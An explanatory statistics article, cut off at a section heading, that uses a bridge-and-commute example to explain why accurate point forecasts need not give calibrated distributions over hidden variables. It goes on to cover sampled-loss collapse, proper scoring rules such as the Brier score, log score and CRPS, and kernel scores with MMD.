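# Why accurate point predictions do not guarantee calibrated distributions over hidden variables

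## What do point prediction, hidden variable and calibration mean?

A forecasting model predicts something that people can later observe, such as tomorrow's rainfall, next month's sales or the length of a drive. Many such models also assign probabilities to unobserved quantities that help cause the outcome, and users may care about these quantities more than about the forecast. *Learning Latent Graph Structures and their Uncertainty* (Manenti, Zambon and Alippi, 2025) gives the spread of infections as a case where uncertainty about unseen connections matters to a decision, and warns that a badly learned model of those connections can lead to flawed decisions. A model can predict accurately and still assign the wrong probabilities to unobserved quantities. Explaining why requires care, because "prediction" and "calibration" each have more than one meaning.

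### The bridge and the log

A driver makes the same trip across a river every morning. The trip takes 30 minutes if the bridge is open and 50 if it is shut, because the driver then has to take another road. The bridge is open with probability 0.7. A forecaster receives the driver's log, which contains only the journey times (30, 30, 50, 30 and so on).

If the forecaster has to give one number for tomorrow's journey, that number is a point prediction. Gneiting (2009) argues in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that forecasts should be probabilistic, but grants that many situations call for a single value because of a decision, a reporting rule or tradition. Judging point predictions requires a loss, a function that assigns a penalty to each pair of prediction and outcome. Two common choices are the squared error, (prediction − outcome)², and the absolute error, |prediction − outcome|.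 The forecaster averages the penalty over many cases, and a lower average is better.

A prediction of 40 minutes is wrong by 10 every morning, so its average squared error is 100. A prediction of 36 is 6 minutes too long when the bridge is open and 14 too short when it is shut, which gives 0.7 × 36 + 0.3 × 196 = 84. No other single number has a lower expected squared error than that. The remaining 84 is no fault of the forecaster's, since the bridge opens and shuts at random and the log gives no warning. An "optimal" point prediction therefore means one with the lowest expected loss, and it can still miss every single day, as 36 does here. (Under the absolute error a different number comes out best, because each loss rewards its own summary of the possible outcomes.)

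Scientists commonly judge forecasts this way. Gneiting counted the papers in the 2008 volumes of several journals that reported predictive performance as an average loss on point forecasts. In the *International Journal of Forecasting*, 32 of 41 papers did so, and 21 of those used squared error. In *Monthly Weather Review*, 63 papers did so, and 58 of those used squared error.

Instead of one number, the forecaster could give a predictive distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible value of the outcome, such as 0.7 to 30 minutes and 0.3 to 50. Statisticians call a summary of a distribution a functional, and applying one to the predictive distribution gives a point prediction. The mean and the median are both functionals, and here they equal 36 and 30 minutes.

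The state of the bridge is a hidden variable, or latent variable, meaning that it helps to produce the outcome but does not appear in the data. Social scientists use such variables heavily but have never quite agreed on a definition, and *Latent Variables in Psychology and the Social Sciences* (Bollen, 2002) discusses several. Under one of them, which teaching notes from PSU Psychology take from Bollen, a variable is latent if its value is missing for at least some cases in the sample. The state of the bridge qualifies because the log has no column for it. A stricter definition that Bollen also discusses excludes any variable that one can calculate from the observed ones. Under that definition the bridge is a doubtful case, since someone who already knew the length of both routes could infer its state from each journey time. The looser definition is more useful here because it leaves open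 how much the observed data reveal about a hidden variable, which is the question in dispute.

### How a hidden variable produces an outcome

Manenti and colleagues write the general case in two lines:

A ~ P(A)

y = f(x, A)

Here A is the hidden variable, a random draw from the hidden distribution P(A). The function f combines A with an input x, which the forecaster can see, to produce the outcome y. Once x is known, all the remaining randomness in y comes from A. In the paper's own application, A is an adjacency matrix, a table of zeros and ones that records which members of a network are linked. In an earlier version under the same title, Manenti, Zambon and Alippi (2024) state that the theory holds for any discrete hidden variable, and their examples of links that come and go include traffic under road closures and temporary detours. The bridge is about the smallest network of this kind.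 If A = 1 when it is open and A = 0 when it is shut, the function is f(A) = 50 − 20A, with no input x.

P(A) and f together determine how often each outcome occurs. To find the probability of a given outcome, take every hidden state that f turns into that outcome and add up the probabilities of those states:

P(y | x) = the sum of P(a) over all states a for which f(x, a) = y

Mathematicians call the result the push-forward of P(A) through f. For the bridge, the sum has one term for each journey time, so P(30) = 0.7 and P(50) = 0.3. A finer description of the bridge could give the hidden variable three states: open (0.7), shut for a passing ship (0.2) and shut for repairs (0.1). Both closures lead to the same detour, so the sum for a 50-minute journey has two terms, and P(50) = 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.

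The logged times depend on both how often the bridge is open and how long each route takes. If the bridge were open only half the time, the log would hold equal numbers of 30-minute and 50-minute times. If the detour took an hour, the shares would stay at 0.7 and 0.3, but the longer time would be 60 minutes instead of 50.

A model of this process has its own hidden distribution and function, each with trainable parameters. The training data are pairs (x, y) with no values of A, so the model can learn about P(A) only through y.

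### Two senses of calibration

The older sense of the word comes from probability forecasting. A forecaster is well calibrated, wrote Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, in 1982, if the events to which he gives a probability of 30 percent turn out to happen 30 percent of the time in the long run, and likewise for other probabilities. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, put this as an equation. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and let p(x) be the probability that the forecaster announces on seeing x. Calibration in the frequency sense means that

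E[y | p(x) = v] = v

for every value v that the forecaster ever announces, where E stands for the average. The idea extends from one event to a whole predictive distribution. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, describe the strongest version, auto-calibration, under which the distribution of the outcome, among all cases that received a given forecast, equals that forecast. It is the strongest version, they explain, that one can state in terms of the forecast and the outcome alone. Hidden variables do not come into it.

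Frequency calibration is useful for making decisions. Gopalan and Hu consider someone who loses 0.9 by getting wet without an umbrella and 0.1 by carrying one on a dry day. If the person knows the true probability of rain, the best policy is to carry the umbrella whenever that probability is at least 0.1. If the person has only a calibrated forecast, the best policy that relies on the forecast alone is to apply the same threshold to it.

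Yet a forecaster can be calibrated with almost no knowledge. Dawid remarked that this would be true of someone who gave the long-term frequency of rain as the forecast every day. In the bridge example, that person announces a probability of 0.7 for a 30-minute journey each morning, and over 1,000 mornings about 700 journeys do take 30 minutes. Suppose a second forecaster has a tide table. Ships come upriver at high water, and on half of all mornings high water comes when the driver needs to cross. The bridge is open with probability 0.5 on those mornings and 0.9 on the others, and the second forecaster announces these probabilities. Over 1,000 mornings, the journey takes 30 minutes on about 250 of the 500 high-water mornings and 450 of the other 500, again 700 in total, so both forecasters are perfectly calibrated. They can announce 0.7 and 0.5 on the same high-water morning without contradiction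 because each figure is an average over a different group of mornings. But only the forecaster with the tide table can help the driver decide when to leave early.

The same thing happens with continuous outcomes, where a popular check can miss it. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) simulated 10,000 rounds of a simple weather-like process. In each round they drew a current state from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then an outcome from a normal distribution centred on that state, also with variance 1. An ideal forecaster knew the state and gave exactly the second distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignored the state and always gave the long-run distribution of outcomes, with mean 0 and variance 2. The check records how much probability each forecast placed at or below the value that occurred. For an ideal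 forecaster, these numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the simulation they did so for both forecasters, although only one used the current state. Gneiting and colleagues conclude that forecasts should also be judged on sharpness, meaning how concentrated they are, and that the sharper of two calibrated forecasters should be preferred.

The ICLR Blogposts article *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* illustrates the point with an image classifier that is right half the time. If the classifier reports a confidence of 0.5 on every image, it is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user tell good answers from bad. A classifier that reports 0.8 on half of the images and 0.2 on the other half can also be calibrated. If it is, a user who keeps only the answers with 0.8 confidence gets answers that are right 80 percent of the time.

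In the other sense of calibration, used by Manenti and colleagues, a modelled hidden distribution is calibrated when it matches the true one. They measure the mismatch at each input x with a quantity that is zero only if the two distributions are equal, then average it over the inputs. Matching the true distribution in this way can be called latent calibration. In the bridge example, a model that gives "open" a probability of 0.6 instead of the true 0.7 lacks latent calibration, however well it predicts journey times.

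Latent calibration requires correct probabilities, not knowledge of whether the bridge is open on a particular morning. In the plain version of the example, a constant forecast of 0.7 satisfies it. Once the inputs include the tide table, however, the true hidden distribution is 0.5 on some mornings and 0.9 on others, and latent calibration requires the forecast to match both. The constant 0.7 then fails, though it is still calibrated in the frequency sense, so latent calibration is the stronger requirement. A long record of forecasts and outcomes is enough to test frequency calibration, at least for a single event. Testing latent calibration would mean comparing the forecast with P(A), which is unknown and of which the forecaster has no sample, so, as Manenti and colleagues point out, nobody can estimate the mismatch directly from the data.

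The stronger demand may not always make sense. Dawid thought the frequency notion had the advantage of avoiding the "true" probability of rain on a given day, an idea he found hard to give any practical meaning. Gneiting and colleagues assume a true distribution in their theory but say that it remains hypothetical in practice. This doubt matters little for the bridge, because a camera on the bank could record how often the bridge is open, and 0.7 is the share of mornings on which it would be open in the long run. If no instrument could ever record a hidden variable, the notion of its true distribution depends much more on the model that contains it.

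### Two inferences

A model with the right f and the right P(A) has the right predictive distribution as well, because the push-forward is a plain calculation. From the predictive distribution it is one more calculation to the point prediction. The order of dependence is

P(A) → P(y | x) → point prediction

Someone who trusts a model's probability that the bridge is open because the model predicts journey times well is making two inferences, and either can be wrong. The first, from point prediction to observed distribution, is that a model with the lowest possible loss must also have the right probabilities for 30 and 50 minutes. The second, from observed distribution to hidden distribution, is that a model with the right probabilities for journey times must also have the right probability that the bridge is open.

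The steps call for different remedies. A forecaster can improve the inference to the observed distribution by changing the loss, for instance to a scoring rule, which is a loss on whole forecast distributions. The inference to the hidden distribution depends on f and on what the forecaster knows about the river besides the log.

If a model predicts the driver's journey times as well as any model could from an arbitrarily long log, under what conditions must it also assign a probability of 0.7 to an open bridge?

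## Why can the best point predictions leave the hidden distribution wrong?

A model that predicts journey times with a single number needs only enough information about the bridge to get that number right. The loss determines how much information that takes.

### The summary that each loss rewards

Suppose journey times have mean m and variance v, the average squared distance from the mean. A prediction of c minutes then has an expected squared error of v + (c − m)². The forecaster cannot change v, and the other term is zero only at c = m, so predicting the mean minimizes the expected squared error. For the bridge, m is 36 and v is 84.

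The median minimizes expected absolute error. Suppose we raise a prediction of 30 minutes by one minute. The error grows by a minute on the 70 percent of mornings when the bridge is open and shrinks by a minute on the other 30 percent, so the average error rises by 0.4 minutes. Each further minute up to 50 adds the same amount. In general, raising a prediction reduces the average error as long as more than half of the probability lies above it, which stops being true at the median.

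A driver with a train to catch may mind arriving late much more than arriving early. Quantile loss reflects this by penalizes each minute the journey runs over the prediction by α and each minute it falls short by 1 − α. The best prediction is the α-quantile, roughly the value that the outcome stays at or below with probability α. With α = 0.9, the penalty for each minute over is nine times the penalty for each minute under. Each minute added to a prediction of 30 then lowers the expected penalty for running over by 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and raises the expected penalty for falling short by only 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, so the best prediction is 50. The same knowledge of the bridge can therefore lead to a prediction of 36, 30 or 50 minutes, depending on the loss function.

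Gneiting calls a loss consistent for a functional if, whatever the true distribution, no prediction has a lower expected loss than the functional's value. The loss is strictly consistent if every other prediction does worse. A cleverer formula need not reveal more about the distribution. By a theorem of the statistician Leonard Savage, which Gneiting restates, the reasonably smooth losses that are consistent for the mean are exactly those of the form

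S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)

where x is the prediction, y is the outcome and φ is a convex function, one whose graph curves upward. Setting φ(x) = x² gives squared error. Other choices of φ weigh large and small errors differently, but the mean is still the best prediction under all of them.

A point score can rank a forecaster who knows the whole distribution below one who knows nothing. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset. A "statistician" knew the process that generated them and predicted the correct mean each day, while a "pessimist" predicted 0.05 every day. The pessimist had the lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. The median minimizes expected absolute error, but the statistician reported the mean, and the distribution was so skewed that its median was less than half its mean. A forecaster with the same knowledge who reported the median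 had an average absolute error of 0.86.

### Why every model with the right summary ties for first place

Manenti and colleagues turn this observation into a proposition about hidden variables. Their model has parameters θ for the hidden distribution and ψ for the function f, and together these determine a predictive distribution P_θψ(y | x). The model reports T[P_θψ(y | x)], where T is the functional that goes with the loss ℓ (the mean for squared error, the median for absolute error). Its expected loss is

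L(θ, ψ) = E_x E_y [ ℓ( y, T[P_θψ(y | x)] ) ]

with x and y following their true distributions. The proposition assumes that some setting of the parameters reproduces the true hidden distribution and the true f. Under that assumption, L is as low as possible for every θ and ψ whose summary T[P_θψ(y | x)] equals the true summary T[P(y | x)] at almost every input x.

By definition, T gives the prediction with the lowest expected loss, so a model with the true distribution attains the minimum. Any other model whose summary agrees with the true one makes the same prediction at every input, so it has the same loss on every outcome. It therefore attains the minimum too, even if its predictive distribution differs from the true one.

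The proposition assumes that the model can represent the truth exactly, but the model can also represent alternatives that predict equally well. A longer log or a better training algorithm would not solve this problem, because L is already an average over the true distribution.

The proposition about the distribution of outcomes also has a consequence for the hidden distribution, P(A). The right f and the right P(A) always give the right distribution of outcomes, so a model with the right f but the wrong distribution of journey times must have the wrong P(A).

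Gneiting has a related theorem about forecasters who report a whole distribution. If someone reduces the reported distribution to a functional and then applies a loss consistent for that functional, the result is a proper scoring rule, which means no report has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution. However, every distribution with the same value of the functional has the same expected penalty as the true one.

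### The bridge under absolute error

Let p be the model's probability that the bridge is open. If p is above 0.5, the model's median journey time is 30 minutes, and the expected absolute error of predicting that median is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 20 = 6 minutes, whether p is 0.51, 0.7 or 0.99. If p is below 0.5, the model predicts 50 minutes and the expected error is 0.7 × 20 = 14 minutes. The loss therefore changes only at p = 0.5. Training usually adjusts a parameter by following the slope of the loss, which is zero on either side of that step, so a model that starts at p = 0.95 stays there. Its user will expect the bridge to be shut on one morning in twenty, when it is actually shut on six in twenty.

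Extra information about the mornings does not necessarily help. Suppose the model also receives the tide table, and the true probability of an open bridge is 0.5 on high-water mornings and 0.9 on the rest. On a high-water morning, any prediction from 30 to 50 minutes has an expected absolute error of 10 minutes, because moving closer to one outcome moves it equally far from the other. Every p from 0 to 1 is therefore optimal on high-water mornings, and every p above 0.5 is optimal on the rest.

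Manenti and colleagues give a counterexample with the same structure. They take one yes/no hidden variable whose true probability of "yes", θ*, exceeds one half, and a function f that gives a larger output for "yes" than for "no" at every input. The model has the correct f. Its median is the "yes" output for any θ above one half, so all these values of θ minimise the loss at every input.

Larger systems behave in a similar way. In the 2024 version of their paper, Manenti and colleagues simulated a network of 12 nodes in which each possible link was present with probability either 0 or 0.75. They kept f at its true value and varied p, the probability assigned to all the links in the 0.75 group, from 0.5 to 1. The expected absolute error was almost flat from p = 0.725 upward, and they describe the losses in that range as statistically equivalent. A model that treated those links as permanent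 would have predicted about as well as one that used the correct probability. A loss that compared whole distributions of outcomes, computed on the same data, had a clear minimum near 0.75.

The flat stretch begins at 0.5 for the bridge and near 0.725 for the network. The threshold can be higher when the outcome depends on several hidden variables together. If the driver's route crossed two bridges, each independently open with probability p, both would be open with probability p². The median journey would be the fastest one only if p² exceeded one half, which requires p above about 0.71.

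A quantile loss moves the step to p = α, because a model's α-quantile is 30 minutes if p is greater than α and 50 minutes if p is less. An accurate forecast of the 0.6-quantile (30 minutes) implies that p is at least 0.6, and an accurate forecast of the 0.8-quantile (50 minutes) implies that p is at most 0.8. Each quantile gives one bound on p, so a forecaster who wants the exact value needs many quantiles or a different kind of loss.

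### When the mean is enough

Squared error does much better on the bridge. A model with probability p predicts its mean, 30p + 50(1 − p) = 50 − 20p, and its expected squared error is

84 + (50 − 20p − 36)² = 84 + 400(p − 0.7)²

The only minimum is at p = 0.7. A forecaster who knows both route times could also find p from the best prediction by solving 36 = 50 − 20p, which has only one solution. So a point loss can be enough to recover a hidden distribution. It is enough here because there are only two hidden states, with different known journey times, which leaves a single unknown probability for the best prediction to determine.

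If the model has to learn the route times too, the argument fails. A detour of 60 minutes with p = 0.8 gives a mean of 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 60 = 36, and so does a detour of 42 minutes with p = 0.5. Anyone who looked at the log would reject both models, because it contains journeys of 50 minutes and none of 42 or 60. But both models predict the same mean as the true model, so their mean squared error is also 84, and training on this loss alone does not favor the true model.

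A third hidden state causes trouble even for a forecaster who knows f exactly. Suppose that the bridge can also be down to one lane, in which case the trip takes 40 minutes. Consider two distributions over "open", "one lane" and "shut":

| | Open (30 min) | One lane (40 min) | Shut (50 min) | Mean | Median | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
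| Model | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 40 | 40 | 80 |

The model predicts 40 minutes under either loss, with an expected squared error of 50 and an expected absolute error of 5, the same as for the true distribution. Any other model that gives equal probabilities to "open" and "shut" also has a mean of 40 and a median at 40, even one that assigns probability 1 to the bridge being down to one lane. The differences matter to a driver whose train leaves in 45 minutes, because the true chance of missing it is 25 percent, while the chance under the model in the table is 40 percent.

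Each hidden state in this example has its own journey time, so a correct distribution of journey times would give a correct distribution for the bridge. The error arises entirely in the step from the point prediction to the distribution of journey times.

Means for different inputs can sometimes supply information that a single mean leaves out. Suppose that on market days the detour is crowded and takes 70 minutes, while the other two times and the three probabilities stay the same. The true mean on market days is 0.25 × 30 + 0.5 × 40 + 0.25 × 70 = 45 minutes, but the model in the table predicts 48, which raises its squared error. The two true means together determine all three probabilities. They differ by 5 minutes, which is 20 times the probability that the bridge is shut, so that probability must be 0.25. The ordinary mean of 40 then determines the other two.

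For a known f, the mean at each input gives one linear equation in the hidden probabilities. Minimizing squared error therefore recovers the hidden distribution if the inputs give enough independent equations to solve for all the probabilities. Predicting the median correctly does not guarantee recovery. In the counterexample of Manenti and colleagues, every θ above one half remains optimal however much the input varies.

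### Averaging the loss over sampled states

So far, the loss has applied to a single summary of the model's distribution. Many methods for training models with hidden variables instead draw a hidden state from the model, compute the outcome that would follow from it, apply the loss to that outcome, and average the loss over many draws. For instance, in *Sparse Graph Learning from Spatiotemporal Time Series*, Cini, Zambon and Alippi (2022) learn a distribution over graphs by minimising the expected loss of forecasts made with sampled graphs. Sampling can also save computation, because a sampled graph contains few links and later steps can skip the missing ones.

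For squared error, the two procedures minimise different quantities:

squared error of the summary: (y − E_A[f(A)])²

averaged squared error: E_A[(y − f(A))²]

They differ only in whether the average over A comes before or after the squaring, but the effect on p is drastic. An identity from Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) gives the size of the difference. For any weighted set of predictions, the average squared error of the individual predictions equals the squared error of their weighted mean plus their spread around that mean. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves this briefly by subtracting and adding the weighted mean inside the square and then expanding. The cross term cancels because deviations from a mean average to zero.

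*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) uses this identity to explain why an average of several AI forecasters beats its average member, and by how much. The gain is larger when the members disagree more. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) treats it as the one case in which researchers could consider the problem of defining diversity solved. In training by averaged loss, however, the spread counts against the model, which is penalized for its uncertainty as well as for the error of its mean.

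In the bridge example the sampled predictions are 30 with probability p and 50 with probability 1 − p, so their spread is 400p(1 − p). Adding this to the squared error of the mean gives

84 + 400(0.7 − p)² + 400p(1 − p) = 84 + 400(0.49 − 0.4p)

The p² terms cancel, leaving a straight line that falls as p rises. Within the allowed range, the line is lowest at p = 1, where the model assigns no probability to the bridge being closed. A direct count gives the same line. The sampled journey time differs from the real one by 20 minutes with probability 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p, which is then multiplied by 400.

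| Modelled probability of "open" | Absolute error of the median | Squared error of the mean | Averaged squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 14 | 120 | 216 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 88 | 184 |
| 0.7 (true) | 6 | 84 | 168 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 100 | 136 |
| 1 | 6 | 120 | 120 |

The true probability has an averaged loss of 168, twice the unavoidable 84, because the real bridge and the sampled one vary equally. Averaged absolute error, which equals 20(0.7 − 0.4p) = 14 − 8p, is also lowest at p = 1. The absolute error of the median is the same for all values of p above 0.5, but the averaged version pushes the model to p = 1.

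In practice, p may never quite reach 1. Models commonly compute a probability as p = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), where a is an unbounded number adjusted in training. The slope of the averaged squared error with respect to a is −160p(1 − p), so training always increases a, but more and more slowly as p nears 1. A model may output a probability of 0.96 only because training stopped at that point.

The collapse does not depend on squared error or on having only two states. In *Techniques for Learning Binary Stochastic Feedforward Neural Networks*, Raiko, Berglund and colleagues (2014) studied networks whose hidden units switch on and off at random. They proved that, when training scores one sample at a time, a hidden unit "never prefers a stochastic output over a deterministic one". Their argument uses an idea from game theory: a random choice's expected score is a weighted average of the options' scores,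 so it cannot beat the best option. The same reasoning applies to a graph with independent links, one link at a time. If the other links' probabilities are held fixed, the expected loss is linear in the remaining link's probability, so moving that probability to at least one of 0 or 1 does not raise the loss. Doing this for every link leaves a single graph with no randomness.

The same thing happens to a classifier that draws its answers from its own probabilities and is penalised by a fixed amount for each mistake. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) points out that such a classifier does best by always answering with the most likely class, though the paper mainly concerns a similar collapse in distributions over probabilities.

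Whether a network can reach the deterministic solution depends on its design. *Path Sample-Analytic Gradient Estimators for Stochastic Binary Networks* (2020) proves that if every unit has its own adjustable scale and bias, some effectively deterministic parameter setting does at least as well as any random one. The network can enlarge a unit's input until the noise no longer affects the result. Convolutional networks have less freedom because they reuse the same weights across an image. Training still moves them towards determinism, but it stops short because full determinism is not the best state available to them.

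If training can also change f, the hidden variable may stop affecting the prediction. If f gives a journey of 36 minutes for both states of the bridge, the averaged squared error is 84 for every p, lower than anything in the last column of the table, and the model makes the best possible point prediction without using the bridge. The same training run can therefore produce good forecasts and a poor hidden distribution. In a simulated network, Manenti and colleagues found that training with averaged squared error brought the forecasts to within about 2 percent of the best achievable squared error but left the link probabilities off by 0.087 on average, compared with 0.025 when training with the squared error of the mean.

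Averaged losses are still a reasonable choice for forecasting. When a method aims to find one sparse graph that predicts well, it doesn't matter if its distribution shrinks to that graph, and Manenti and colleagues remark that earlier work made graphs random mainly to keep them sparse. The problem arises when someone reads the resulting probabilities as estimates of how often a link is really there.

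### Keeping the spread

A forecaster who wants to go on sampling can reduce the distortion by averaging several samples before applying the loss. With M independent draws, the spread of their mean is 400p(1 − p)/M, and for M of 2 or more the expected loss is lowest at

p = (0.7M − 0.5)/(M − 1)

Two draws give p = 0.9, five give 0.75 and twenty give about 0.71. Squared error also has an exact solution that needs only two independent draws, A₁ and A₂. The product (y − f(A₁))(y − f(A₂)) has the same average as the squared error of the mean, so it adds no penalty for spread.

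Raiko and colleagues make the corresponding change for models that assign probabilities to outcomes. They average the probability of the observed outcome over the draws, then take the logarithm. In one of their examples, an outcome is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each of two hidden states makes a different one of these values 90 percent likely. With this score, a model that chooses between the states at random gets log 0.5, or −0.30 in base 10. A model that always picks the same state averages −0.52, which is worse, so the score favors keeping the randomness.

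Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, keep the averaged absolute error but subtract half the expected distance between two independent samples from the model. Without the subtraction, they note, the model would become deterministic and predict the median. In the bridge example the averaged absolute error is 14 − 8p and half the expected distance is 20p(1 − p), so the difference is

14 − 28p + 20p²

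which is lowest at p = 0.7. In the three-state example, where squared and absolute error could not tell the two distributions apart, this loss is 3.75 for the true one and 4.2 for the other.

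## When does a proper scoring rule recover the distribution of what is observed?

For a single number such as a journey time, the corrected loss of Shen and Meinshausen is the same as an older loss, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The CRPS is one of a family of losses whose average is lowest when the forecast is the true distribution, whatever that distribution is. Glenn Brier started the search for such losses in 1950, when he wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". John McCarthy stated the general condition for them in 1956, as Waghmare and Ziegel recount in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025).

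Let S(Q, y) be the penalty on a forecast distribution Q when the outcome is y, and let S(Q, P) be the average penalty when outcomes follow the true distribution P. The scoring rule S is proper if

S(P, P) ≤ S(Q, P)

for all P and Q. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when Q = P. Under a proper rule, forecasters cannot lower their expected penalty by announcing something other than what they believe. Under a strictly proper rule, any other announcement raises it. The squared error of a forecast's mean is proper but not strictly proper, since many distributions share a mean.

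### Four scoring rules

The Brier score applies to yes/no events. If q is the forecast probability, and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the score is

(q − y)²

The logarithmic score, or log score, is

−log q(y)

where q(y) is the probability (or density, for a continuous outcome) that the forecast gave to what happened. Minimizing its total over a data set amounts to maximum likelihood, the most popular way to estimate a distribution.

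The CRPS is for outcomes on a numerical scale. If F(x) is the forecast probability of an outcome at or below x, then

CRPS(Q, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

where 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if y is at or below x and 0 otherwise. The integral adds up a Brier score for every possible threshold x. The form that Shen and Meinshausen use is equivalent, with X and X′ as two independent draws from the forecast:

CRPS(Q, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

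The energy score extends this formula to outcomes with several components, such as rainfall at ten sites. It replaces the absolute difference with the distance between two points, raised to a power β:

ES(Q, y) = E‖X − y‖^β − ½ E‖X − X′‖^β

For β strictly between 0 and 2, it is strictly proper among distributions for which these averages are finite.

In the bridge example, the first three scores come out as follows:

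| Forecast probability of "open" | Expected Brier score | Expected log score | Expected CRPS (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 5 |
| 0.7 (true) | 0.21 | 0.611 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.765 | 5 |

For instance, a forecast of 0.9 has a Brier score of 0.01 on the 70 percent of mornings when the bridge is open and 0.81 on the other 30 percent, for an average of 0.25. The CRPS here is 20 times the Brier score because F(x) equals q throughout the 20 minutes between the two journey times.

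The log score depends only on the probability the forecast gave to what happened, while the CRPS also depends on how far the forecast was from the outcome. Suppose a trip takes 50 minutes. A forecaster who was certain of 49 has a CRPS of 1, and one who was certain of 30 has a CRPS of 20. Both have an infinite log score because they gave 50 minutes no probability.

If the forecast depends on an input x, the average of a strictly proper score is lowest only when the forecast equals P(y | x) at almost every x. Waghmare and Ziegel restate a theorem showing that no other scoring rules have this property. A forecaster with the tide table must therefore announce 0.5 on high-water mornings and 0.9 on the others to get the lowest average score.

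### Entropy and divergence

The expected score is a sum of two parts:

S(Q, P) = H(P) + d(Q, P)

The entropy H(P) = S(P, P) is the expected penalty on a perfect forecast, which no forecaster can reduce. The divergence d(Q, P) is the extra penalty for announcing Q instead. For the Brier score on the bridge, the sum is 0.21 + (q − 0.7)². For the log score, the entropy is Shannon's, here 0.611, and the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

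0.7 log(0.7/q) + 0.3 log(0.3/(1 − q))

which is 0.082 at q = 0.5 and 0.154 at q = 0.9. (It is also the only f-divergence that comes from a proper scoring rule.)

For a fixed forecast q, the expected Brier score, r(1 − q)² + (1 − r)q², is a straight line in the true probability r. This line touches the concave entropy curve r(1 − r) at r = q and lies above it everywhere else. The Brier score is therefore proper, because the expected score is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. By a theorem of Gneiting and Raftery, under mild conditions, the proper scoring rules are exactly those that arise from a concave entropy in this way, with each forecast's expected score tangent to the entropy at that forecast.

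Scoring rules with different entropy curves rank errors differently. When the true probability is 0.7, the Brier score ranks a forecast of 0.88 above one of 0.5 (0.242 against 0.25, where lower is better), while the log score ranks it below (0.726 against 0.693). More data would not remove this difference, because these are expected scores. If one of the competing forecasts is the true distribution, every strictly proper rule ranks it first, but the ranking of imperfect forecasts can depend on the rule.

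There is another way to split the expected score, which Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick (2024) set out in *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning*:

expected score = calibration error + refinement error

The calibration error is the average divergence between each forecast and the actual frequencies among the cases that received it. The refinement error is the average entropy of those frequencies, so it falls as the forecasts separate the cases better. The forecaster who always says 0.7 and the one with the tide table both have a calibration error of zero, so a calibration check cannot distinguish them. A proper score can still distinguish them by their refinement errors, which under the Brier score are 0.21 for the first and 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.17 for the second.

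### Scoring a model by its samples

Many models can produce samples but cannot compute the probability of a given outcome, which puts the log score out of reach. The CRPS and the energy score need only average distances. They are examples of kernel scores, which have the form

S(Q, y) = E h(X, y) − ½ E h(X, X′)

where h measures how unlike two outcomes are. (It must satisfy a condition called conditional negative definiteness, which ensures that the score is proper.) With m draws from the model, the average of h between each draw and the outcome estimates the first term, and the average over pairs of different draws estimates the second. Neither estimate has any bias, so a few samples and one observed outcome are enough for an unbiased estimate of the score.

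Suppose the model gives "open" a probability q and the trip takes 50 minutes, so the exact CRPS is 20q². We can estimate this from two draws from the model by taking their average distance to the outcome and subtracting half the distance between them. If both draws are 30, which happens with probability q², the estimate is 20 − 0 = 20. If one is 30 and the other 50, the estimate is 10 − 10 = 0. If both are 50, it is also 0. The average estimate is therefore 20q², the same as the exact CRPS.

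Kernel scores are closely related to the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between distributions that researchers first used to test whether two samples have the same source. It starts from a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two outcomes are and implicitly describes each outcome by a list of features, possibly an infinite one. Averaging the features over a distribution gives a single point, and the MMD is the distance between the points for two distributions. Its square is

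MMD²(Q, P) = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y)

where X and X′ come from Q, and Y and Y′ from P. In *Strictly proper kernel scores and characteristic kernels on compact spaces*, Steinwart and Ziegel (2017) prove that, for h = −k, the squared MMD is exactly twice the divergence of the kernel score. With a bounded kernel, the score is therefore strictly proper exactly when the kernel is characteristic, meaning that no two distributions have the same average features.

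The term E k(Y, Y′) compares two outcomes from the true distribution. If conditions differ every morning, the forecaster never sees two outcomes under the same conditions and cannot estimate this term. But the term does not depend on the model, so training can leave it out, and the other two terms need only one outcome. *Efficient pooling of predictions via kernel embeddings* (2024) notes that, for a single outcome y, the kernel score is half the squared MMD between the forecast and a distribution with all its probability on y.

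Even under a strictly proper scoring rule, a badly wrong forecast can have an expected score very close to the best possible. Suppose that journey times are spread evenly between 30 and 50 minutes, and a model predicts only 30.5, 31.5 and so on up to 49.5, each with equal probability. The true probability that a journey takes exactly one of these 20 times is zero, yet the model's expected CRPS is only about 0.004 minutes above the minimum. Steinwart and Ziegel prove that every characteristic kernel has this weakness when the space of possible distributions is infinite-dimensional. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a result that, under weak conditions, for any distribution on the number line there is another with a different tail and an arbitrarily close expected score. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that a model gives very long journeys the right probability.

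### Models that cannot represent the truth

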